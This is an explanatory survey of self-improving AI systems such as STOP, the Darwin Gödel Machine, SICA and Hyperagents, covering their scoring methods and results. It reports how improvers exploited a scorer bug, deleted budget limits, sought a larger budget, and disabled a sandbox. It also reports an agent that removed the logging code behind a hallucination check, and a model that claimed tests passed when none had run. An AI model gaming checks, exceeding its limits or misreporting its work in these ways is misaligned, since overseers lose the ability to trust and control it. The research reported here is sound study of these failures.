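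The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games with unfamiliar rules. Revising the scaffold for each game produced scores 80% higher than spending the same budget on repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games' difficulty, unfamiliarity and detailed feedback.

### Turning the search on the improver

Hu and colleagues pointed out that their improver is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it, and could then improve the agent that ran that search. They called this an exciting direction for future work but did not try it. It would be expensive, since testing 30 candidate improvers with one $300 search each would cost about $9,000, and the results of a single search depend heavily on luck.

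A year earlier, *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) had already made part of its improver changeable. It evolves a population of 50 units, each with two task prompts, which are instructions for answering questions, and one mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting a task prompt. Given a mutation prompt M and a task prompt P, the model returns a new task prompt P′ = LLM(M + P). In some rounds it also rewrites the mutation prompt, following a fixed instruction H, so that M′ = LLM(H + M). The program pairs units at random, scores their task prompts on 100 training questions, and replaces the lower-scoring unit with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation prompt therefore survives when its unit's task prompts score well.

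Promptbreeder is an intermediate case because it evolves its mutation prompts, which are part of the improver, but keeps H, the model and the tournament fixed. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that it adapts the content of its prompts but "not the prompting algorithm itself".

Fernando and colleagues tested whether changing the mutation prompts mattered by replacing those changes with ordinary rewrites of task prompts, using populations of 10. In most cases, scores were lower at the same points in the run. The new mutation prompts therefore seem to help, but they are not necessarily better than the old ones, because a steady supply of different instructions also adds variety to the search. The researchers also recorded how often each mutation prompt produced a better task prompt. This comes close to measuring an improver directly, but the mutation prompts worked on different task prompts,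 some of which were easier to improve than others.

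## STOP: an optimizer applied to its own code

Promptbreeder can rewrite its mutation prompts but not the program that uses them. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) makes the program itself editable. STOP's improver is a short Python program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code, such as a puzzle solver or the improver itself. The improver can change how it searches, but not the model it calls or the rule that scores it. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, describes STOP as a minimal form of recursive self-improvement.

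### How STOP scores an improver

Let L be the base model, s a piece of code that attempts some task, and u a utility function, which runs code and returns a score. An improver I takes all three and returns new code,

s′ = I(u, s, L),

ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s).

STOP also needs a score for improvers. Its meta-utility, û(I), is the average score of the solutions that I produces on a set of tasks D, where each task consists of a utility function and a starting solution:

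û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

The meta-utility is itself a utility function, since it takes a piece of code and returns a number. An improver can therefore work on an improver just as it works on any other code. STOP begins with a seed improver I₀, which people wrote, and in each round the current improver rewrites itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The meta-utility, û, scores every improver from the same starting solutions, which avoids the problem of improvers and agents changing together. A rise in û on fresh test problems is therefore direct evidence that the improver has gotten better, if the improvers have equal budgets.

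### One round of self-improvement

The task in the main experiment is learning parity with noise. Each problem has a hidden set of positions in a 10-bit string, and a string's label depends on whether it has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. The solution code receives 100 labeled strings, with about 5% of the labels wrong, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings within a short time limit. The starting solution is a simple program based on random sampling.

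In the first round, the seed improver receives the meta-utility and its own source code. It puts both into a prompt that asks the model to be creative, propose a new idea and then implement it. With the published settings, it requests six answers, each a complete rewrite of the improver.

The meta-utility then runs each candidate on the parity task five times, because the model's answers vary. In each run, the candidate may call the model up to six times, requesting up to six drafts per call, and it tests its drafts on 20 parity problems. Its score is the average accuracy of the five solutions it returns. The seed improver returns the highest-scoring candidate, which becomes I₁ and carries out the second round. A round used about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

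The model sees the meta-utility's code, but with placeholders in place of the parity task and its starting solution. It therefore can't write parity-specific tricks into the improver, although selection can still favor improvers that happen to suit parity problems.

### Results on the parity task

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 parity problems that the loop hadn't used. The seed improver's solutions were about 61% accurate. Average accuracy rose over the first three rounds, though individual runs didn't always improve from one round to the next.

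The final version of *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2024) added two baselines with no self-improvement. One has the model reason step by step and write a single solution, without testing it. Its average accuracy was 57.7% when the code ran, or 49.6% counting the attempts that failed with an error. The other is a simple greedy improver that makes as many calls as the rules allow, keeps the best solution and starts again from it. It used more of the allowed calls than the seed did and scored 64.2%, about three points higher.

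Weaker models mostly failed to improve their improvers. With GPT-3.5, only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%, and average performance fell. GPT-3.5 usually proposed sensible ideas, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. Some of its improvers returned their input unchanged, which ended progress because such an improver also returns itself when applied to its own code. Average performance fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open-weight model, because many of its edits were harmless changes to documentation or wording.

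GPT-3.5's seed improver started at 65% on parity, four points above GPT-4's, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 was therefore better at improving parity solutions but much worse at improving the improver. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in newer models. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized for coding, improved its own agent less than the smaller Qwen3.6, which reasons better on general tests. The paper's explanation is that editing a scaffold is a coding task, but deciding what to edit requires working out why the current scaffold failed.

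Newer evidence also suggests that the strength of the base model matters. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) cites an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process while it ran. This process beat human-designed pipelines when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was of medium strength. The paper argues that expanding a scaffold helps only as far as the frozen model allows.

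### Transfer to other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether an improver from the parity runs transferred to five tasks it hadn't worked on. They chose one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds, and didn't train or edit it further. The seed improver was given the same starting solutions.

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
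| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The largest gain was on 3SAT, where a program must find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 conditions. The gain on Maxcut, where the goal is to find the best way to split a network in two, fell in between. The smallest gain was on quadratic assignment, where the goal is to find a good placement of 15 facilities at 15 locations. The starting solution for quadratic assignment, which GPT-4 had written, already used simulated annealing, a standard search method for such problems.

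The seed improver requests one batch of six drafts at a temperature of 0.7, where temperature controls how random the model's answers are. The improved version requests three batches, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and asks the model to focus on different aspects of the problem. It stores scores to avoid testing the same draft twice, and returns the best draft from all three batches. A step meant to adjust the temperatures according to the scores has no effect, because the loop continues with its original three values.

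The improved improver therefore chooses from up to 18 drafts, while the seed chooses from six. Both stay within the same limit of 36, but they do not use the model equally. A seed improver that requested three ordinary batches would have been a useful control.

Extra drafts alone can't easily explain the 3SAT result. If the best of six drafts solves 21.2% of the formulas on average, the best of 18 equally good, independent drafts can average at most

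1 − (1 − 0.212)³ ≈ 51%.

The improved improver reached 75.1%, so its varied prompts and temperatures probably also helped. But the published table has no margins of error, and chance may account for part of the difference. The same calculation gives ceilings of 83% for string grid distance and 93% for parity without noise. The improved improver scored below both ceilings, so the extra drafts could account for the whole gain on those tasks.

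These results are good evidence that the improver got better under a fixed limit on calls, but weaker evidence that it got more out of each call. An improver that learns to use more of its allowed calls has still improved, but it can't improve further in this way once it uses all of them.

The paper also proves a bound on how well an improver's score generalizes to new tasks from the same distribution. For programs of up to l characters from an alphabet of size a, the gap between the average score on n training tasks and the expected score on new ones is below

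√((l ln a + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For an improver of 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, guaranteeing a gap below 10 percentage points would take about 920,000 training tasks. STOP trained on a single task, so the case for transfer rests on the experiments.

### Whether the improver got better at improving itself

Each round of STOP selects the improver that produces the best parity solutions, not the one that writes the best improvers. Zelikman and colleagues reason that an improver that is good at improving task code is likely to be good at writing improvers too. They call this a heuristic and note that a better improver of task code "need not be better at optimizing itself". The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a similar assumption.

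The heuristic failed in one case from the GPT-3.5 runs. Some improvers randomly replaced pieces of text in the code they received, with a small chance of a change on each line. Parity solutions are short and often still worked afterward, but the improver's own code is longer, so it was more likely to break when the improver rewrote itself.

A swap would have tested for recursive gain. The first round already shows what happens when the seed rewrites the seed, since the result is I₁. Zelikman and colleagues could also have had I₃ rewrite the seed, and then checked whether

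û(I₃(û, I₀, L)) > û(I₁).

If so, three rounds of self-improvement would have produced a better improver of improvers. The comparison would need several runs of each improver and the same number of candidate rewrites for both, since I₃ could otherwise do better just by generating more of them.

An appendix to the paper defines a score that would reward self-optimization directly. It applies to a maximizer M, which is like an improver but needs no starting solution. Let ũ(M) be M's average score on ordinary tasks. The recursive score is

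u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

In the first case, M works on the tasks. In the second, M writes a new maximizer, and another random draw determines whether the new one works on the tasks or writes a further successor. The process uses 1/λ maximizer calls on average. With λ = 1/2, half of M's expected score comes from its own work, a quarter from the work of the maximizer it writes, and the rest from later generations. The experiments used the simpler û, and according to the 2023 version of the paper, a score covering self-optimization takes more computation to evaluate.

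Later rounds tended to bring smaller and less creative changes, such as storing earlier scores or adding a temperature schedule to an existing method, but there were exceptions. In one run of ten rounds, the improver first began to vary the temperature and then to stop early when it made no progress. It began alternating between exploring at a high temperature and using a lower one only in the seventh round, and in the eighth it added a counter to track which worked better.

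The program this run produced never prompts the model to build on the solutions it keeps, though it looks like a sophisticated search. It keeps its three best solutions and divides its calls among them, but its code writes the prompt only once, before the search begins, using the original solution. The seed improver could build on earlier solutions only by running again on its own output, so ten rounds of self-improvement hadn't produced a working version of the greedy baseline's main idea.

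### An accuracy above 1,000%

An early version of the parity score gave some solutions an accuracy of over 1,000%. The scoring code counted how many predictions matched the true labels and divided by the number of test strings. Some solutions returned predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the code gave them these scores instead of raising an error.

NumPy, the numerical library that the scoring code used, can produce this result from random guesses. If the code compares a column of 20 predictions with a row of 20 answers, NumPy compares every prediction with every answer. About half of the 400 comparisons match by chance. Dividing 200 matches by 20 test strings gives an accuracy of 1,000%. The published scoring code prevents this by flattening both arrays first.

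In STOP, such an error affects more than one solution. The meta-utility averages task scores, so an improver that produces wrongly shaped predictions would easily outscore one that produces valid predictions, and it would then be used for the next round of improvement. The recorded gain would be very large, but the improver would only have become better at triggering a fault in the evaluator.

Budget limits created a similar problem. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce the limits, most early programs still obeyed them, but those that didn't scored higher and were selected. The limits were first written in the seed improver's prompt, and later versions of the improver often deleted them for "simplification". The researchers then moved them to the description of the utility function, outside the code the improver could edit. At least one proposed improver still tried to open a second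 connection to the model with a larger budget.

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a rewritten improver would bypass a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. They generated 10,000 rewrites with each model and searched the text for two commands that indicated a bypass. The bypass rate was 0.42% for GPT-4 and 0.12% for GPT-3.5, and adding a warning to the code didn't reduce it. The generated comments typically gave efficiency as the reason for removing the sandbox.

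### Limits of the experiment

The base model's weights stayed frozen, so every new search method had to come from what GPT-4 had learned in training. Many of the methods were familiar, including beam search, which keeps a few of the best solutions and expands each one. Some proposals resembled scaffolds published later, such as Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and appeared after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021.

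The tasks are small, and a computer can score a solution in seconds or less. STOP depends on this speed because evaluating an improver once requires scoring many task solutions. If each test took an hour, the procedure would be very slow. Zelikman and colleagues therefore didn't try it on realistic software engineering problems. They also didn't believe that its scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand.

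STOP also keeps only one improver at a time. If a round produces a worse improver, the next round has to use that improver to fix the problem. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would let the system return to an earlier version.

### Extensions in 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of STOP's experiment with newer models, but some later systems develop its idea. *EvoX* (2026) changes its search strategy during a single run. It keeps a population of solutions, and when progress stalls, a language model writes a new strategy based on the earlier strategies, their results and the state of the population. A separate loop writes the strategies, so a strategy doesn't rewrite itself as STOP's improver does. The strategies take over at different points in the search, which makes their raw gains hard to compare.

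*Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to STOP's design. It has a population of task agents and a population of optimizers, which are improvers written as programs that build prompts. In each round, several optimizers work on the same task agents, and those whose new agents score higher gain points under the Elo rating system used in chess. One optimizer then reads a sample of the optimizer population and writes a new optimizer. Because the competing optimizers start from the same agents, their ratings also avoid the diagonal problem.

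Liu and colleagues tested the system on three geometry problems with a budget equivalent to 10 million output tokens. Two of these were the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and packing circles into a fixed space. The table gives the average of the best scores, normalized for each problem.

| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
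| Hand-written optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Best evolved optimizer, frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| 50 hand-picked optimizers that never change | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Full system | 0.963 | 0.987 |

The frozen optimizer is the most direct test of improver gain. Liu and colleagues replaced the hand-written optimizer with the highest-rated one from a finished run, keeping the same token budget. The replacement did better on both problems in the table but worse on a third, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle among them as large as possible. The token limit makes this comparison stricter than STOP's transfer test, where the improvers could use different shares of their allowance.

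Evolving the optimizers also helped more on some problems than on others. On the kissing number problem, the full system did far better than the 50 fixed optimizers. On circle packing, the two performed almost equally, so a varied set of hand-picked optimizers was enough. Each result comes from only a few runs.

The full system reached higher peak scores than the frozen optimizer on all three problems. Liu and colleagues attribute this to optimizers that keep adapting as the task agents change. An optimizer that suits the current agents may be less useful at the start of a new search, so some of the gain may come from specialization rather than a general improvement in skill.

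*Escher-Loop* also does not test recursive gain, for much the same reason as STOP. An optimizer's rating depends on the task agents it produces, and a new optimizer inherits its initial rating from its parent optimizers, so writing excellent successors does not raise an optimizer's own rating.

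## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

STOP's method suits tasks that a computer can score within seconds. Testing an agent that repairs real software costs much more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine, running one agent on 60 repair tasks cost about $350. At that price, testing 50 agents produced by one improver would cost about $17,500.

The designers of self-modifying coding agents avoid this expense by treating a higher coding score as a sign of a better improver. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a plausible example in which a better way of inspecting a codebase may help an agent both fix ordinary bugs and understand its own program. But a benchmark task comes with a description of what needs fixing. An agent that improves itself must also identify its own faults, and a high benchmark score is weaker evidence of that skill.

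### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, April 2025) describes a system called SICA. In each round, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier agents and their results, decides on an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive. If the new version is the best so far, it makes the next one.

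SICA judges agents by a utility that combines their benchmark score with their cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds, and an agent that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility for that problem. An agent that gave up instantly on every problem, at no cost, would get 0.5, the same as one that solved every problem but used almost all the money and time. The utility therefore strongly favors speed on five-minute tasks, although a single self-modification can take an hour.

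Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. One of their tests used 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent must edit the project's code so that it passes tests the agent hasn't seen. The score rose from 17% to 53% in round 14 and ended at 51%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13. With only 50 tasks, small changes mean little, but the overall rise is too large to be luck.

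Much of the early gain came from faster file editing. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, and Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit probably kept its score below what the model could achieve. The agent soon wrote tools that changed only part of a file. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a function or variable. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, rose less, from 65% to 71%.

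In a separate experiment on mathematics and science questions, SICA improved little. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids that SICA added interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

They hoped that better coding skills would make later rounds more productive, so that the gains would compound. The main experiment can't show whether this happened, because it was a single run with no fixed improver for comparison. Another run might have gone quite differently, since early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later suggestions. Few studies check for this kind of luck. Of the 90 that Chen and colleagues examined, only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop.

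### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in May 2025, uses the same shortcut but doesn't always build on the best agent. It picks parents from its archive at random, giving each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's benchmark score and n is how many of its children can still edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's 0.047. The search therefore moves on from a successful agent after a while and gives weaker ones a chance.

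Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a gap is typical when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

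Besides the finer editing tool, the system added workflows that attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result, so some of the gain may come from doing more work on each task. The best SWE-bench agent also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent added only about one point with either Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests measure how well the finished agents program. The Darwin Gödel Machine later failed a test in *Hyperagents* of whether its ability to improve agents transfers.

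### What the ablations show about the improver

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed. In the fixed-improver version, the original agent makes every edit, so a better editing tool helps later agents fix bugs but never helps with the next self-modification. A no-archive version always builds on the latest working agent. A greedy version keeps the archive but always builds on the best agent in it, much as SICA does.

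| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The original agent scored 20% on SWE-bench Verified. The fixed-improver version gained 19 points and the full system gained 30, so most of the headline gain needed no improvement in the improver. The other 11 points suggest that the improver got better, but the full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-improver run, and the two runs worked on different agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which shows that its result is repeatable. Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the other versions.

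The last column comes closer to measuring the improver, because an agent that breaks its own code has failed at self-modification. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the original agent made every edit. One likely reason is that the original agent has to replace a whole file to change one line, which makes mistakes more likely. However, the improvers again worked on different agents, some of which may have been easier to modify safely.

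Self-modification helped little without the archive. The version without an archive could still change its improver, but it produced no more working agents than the version with a fixed improver and gained only three points on SWE-bench Verified. After a bad edit, a worse agent had to make the next edit. The archive and the rule for choosing parents, which no agent could edit, therefore mattered at least as much as the agents' ability to edit themselves.

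Without a swap test, the ablations make an improver gain in coding plausible but don't measure its size.

### The step that tells the agent what to change

The agent edits the code, but a separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses the edit by following a prompt that people wrote. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log of a failed task, the agent's attempted solution, and the official tests with their results. Its instructions are to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and phrase it as an ordinary issue report for the agent to work on.

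In the prompt, the researchers also recommend tools that work in any codebase, warn against endless loops, and explain which kinds of tools the agent already uses well. The system can't change this diagnosis step in any round, so it can't get better at deciding what to improve. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had available, which suggests diagnosis was a hard part of the job.

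SICA has no such division, because the agent itself studies the archive and picks the change. Robeyns and colleagues found that picking the change was one of the main difficulties. The agent struggled to think of ideas that were both new and workable, and each bad idea led to a long editing session and then an expensive round of tests.

Showing o1 the official tests risks building answers to specific tasks into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

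### A gamed check

The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in another experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this problem over 150 rounds, with a maximum score of 2.

To detect invented results, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The check could then no longer detect invented results, although the model could still produce them. Another agent scored 1.67 with genuine measures, such as deleting tool output when no tool had run.

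The agents couldn't see the checking code during this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when agents could see it. A loop using the shortcut would rank the cheating agent as both the best at its task and the most promising improver.

### Whether high scorers have better descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the shortcut by comparing agents' scores with those of their descendants. They borrowed the term "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all of its descendants. Their measure, clade metaproductivity or CMP, is the score that the best agent in a clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

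CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)], over all a′ in the final clade of a.

Here T is the current family tree of agents, a is the agent being judged, U is an agent's true benchmark score, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. An agent with a mediocre score can have a high CMP if its descendants keep improving.

CMP is unknown during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it as the pass rate across all tests in a clade. Suppose each agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 24 each, while agent B passes 24 and its two children pass 33 each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed only 43% of its tests and B's has passed 50%, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. After each test, the system also decides whether to test an existing agent on another task or create a new agent, so it wastes less effort on weak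 agents.

Wang and colleagues then examined finished runs of all three systems. They calculated the correlation between the system's rating of each agent and the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| System | What it uses to rate an agent | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
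|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of its clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. An agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch with the best descendant when calculating the clade rating. Without the weighting, the clade rating's lead over SICA's narrows on SWE-bench Verified, to 0.512 against 0.444, but widens on Polyglot.

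Part of the mismatch between agents' own scores and their descendants' scores comes from when each agent was created. Every agent in a run descends from the original one, so the original always has the best descendants, however low its own score. Other early agents also have more time than late ones to produce a strong descendant.

CMP also reflects more than skill at self-modification. Children inherit their parent's code, so an agent may have strong descendants because it edits well or because its code is a good base for further edits. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined the second possibility by applying the same improvement process to different agents. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any of the four groups. These top scorers may have had less room to improve, or their scores may have been partly luck. The experiment shows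 that a high score is a poor guide to which agent to build on, but it doesn't test how well the high scorers edit code.

Choosing parents by clade produced somewhat better agents. Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and up to 800 task evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini did the tasks. From a starting score of 40%, SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. However, the test had only 60 tasks, so the last two systems differed by just two tasks, and SICA's run broke down early with repeated errors. The difference in computing time was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

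In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also scored 40.1% on unseen tasks from another benchmark, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. These are gains in task performance. The researchers supplied the better rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't revise it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also keeps a separate diagnosis step.

Wang and colleagues proved that a system with perfect knowledge of CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every self-modification takes the same amount. The proof gives a reason to target CMP, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the estimate of CMP that the system actually uses.

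### Learning from self-modification without task scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes benchmark scores from the search. Its agents learn from records of earlier self-modifications, which include the reasoning, commands, errors and resulting code changes. If an agent had trouble reading a long file while editing itself, its successor can see this in the record and build a tool to help.

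The search has two lines of agents, one instructed to develop new capabilities and the other to find better ways of changing course when a plan fails. In each generation, both agents read the two latest records, edit their own code and run any checks they choose. Their successors make the next edits. The agents do their own diagnosis, but the researchers wrote the overall goal and instructions and refined them in pilot runs. The model and the program that runs it stay fixed.

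Sharing records lets one line copy a useful tool from the other. Benchmark scores are little help with this because they don't specify how to combine the useful parts of different agents, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes. In one case, an agent's search tool shortened long lines of text and sometimes cut out the text it had found. The other line of agents spotted this in the record and fixed it, and the first then adopted the fix.

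Yang and colleagues ran ten generations with each of two model families. A stronger model made the edits, and a cheaper one then did the benchmark tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6: start | GPT-5.6: final two agents | DeepSeek V4: start | DeepSeek V4: final two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
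| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

The searches cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6 and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Two other searches, which used benchmark scores, cost more and found agents of similar quality. The average of the two final agents beat the starting agent in all six cases, so practice at self-modification seems to improve ordinary coding. This supports the idea that the two skills overlap. The shortcut also requires the reverse, that agents with better task scores are better at modifying themselves.

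Task scores can fail to reflect improvements in how agents modify themselves. In the sixth generation, a GPT-5.6 agent wrote a tool for reading the records of earlier self-modifications, and later generations used and refined it. The final agents did not use it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks, so a system that selected agents by task score would not have rewarded them for the tool, even though it was useful for self-modification.

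Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which the starting agent made every edit. On SWE-bench Verified, its final agents averaged 74.6% with GPT-5.6, compared with 76.2% for the full system. With DeepSeek, the averages were 83.8% and 86.7%. These differences are about 2 and 3.5 tasks out of 120, and with only one search per version, they could be due to chance. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation, the version with a changing improver scored higher, but the old and new improvers were not tested on the same agent.

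### Gains from newer models

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent had a deliberately simple scaffold, and newer models score much higher with nearly the same scaffold. The Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments reused that agent. Yang and colleagues adapted the agent's design, keeping the shell and whole-file editing but adding a small library of instructions. Their 120 tasks all come from the task sets that Zhang and colleagues had used.

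| Agent | Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, start | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, after 80 rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0% |
| Same starting agent, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests | GPT-5 mini | 40% |
| Adapted starting agent, in SelfSearch | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% |
| Adapted starting agent, in SelfSearch | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% |

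The task sets differ in size, so small gaps in the table mean little. But a simple scaffold with a 2026 model far outperforms the best scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these self-improvement loops produced the newer models, so this larger gain came from outside them.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it no longer considered the benchmark useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. High scores from recent models may therefore partly reflect memorization. Comparing two scaffolds on the same model reduces this problem, but if the model already solves 80% of the tasks, there is little room for one scaffold to score higher than the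 other.

On other benchmarks, rewriting scaffolds can still improve results with newer models, but the gains vary. SelfSearch's best result was an 11-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Beneath the Surface* tested four other methods on the related Terminal-Bench 2, using GPT-5.4 and two existing scaffolds. The starting agents solved 65.9% and 69.9% of the tasks on average over eight attempts. The evolved agents scored between 2.0 points lower and 4.4 points higher than their starting agents, and every one failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once.

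## Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what an agent should change about itself, and the system could not revise it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al., published March 2026, revised November 2026) moves that step into the code the system can edit. The design no longer relies on agents that score better on tasks also being better at improving themselves, so the researchers could try it on work unrelated to programming.

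### One program with two jobs

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both a task agent and an improver. The initial task agent puts the task into a prompt, calls the model once and returns the reply. The initial improver gives the model a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The improver's code also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the instruction includes neither.

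A round runs much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's improver also decides what to change. Because the improver is part of the program, an edit can change the improver's own instructions. The child uses the new instructions if the system later picks it as a parent.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of model calls it makes within each round's time limit. It can't change the base model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also can't change the rule for choosing parents. That rule still favors high scorers with few children, but it now compares each agent with the average of the current top three instead of a fixed score of 50%. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed to prevent agents from tampering with their own evaluation and to keep runs comparable.

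### Results on paper review, robots and code

In the main experiment, each run worked on two unrelated tasks at once for 100 rounds. One was to read a machine learning paper and predict whether a leading conference had accepted it. The other was to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. A reward function is the formula a learning algorithm uses to measure how well the robot is doing. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible, which it wouldn't learn from a reward for walking.

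The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
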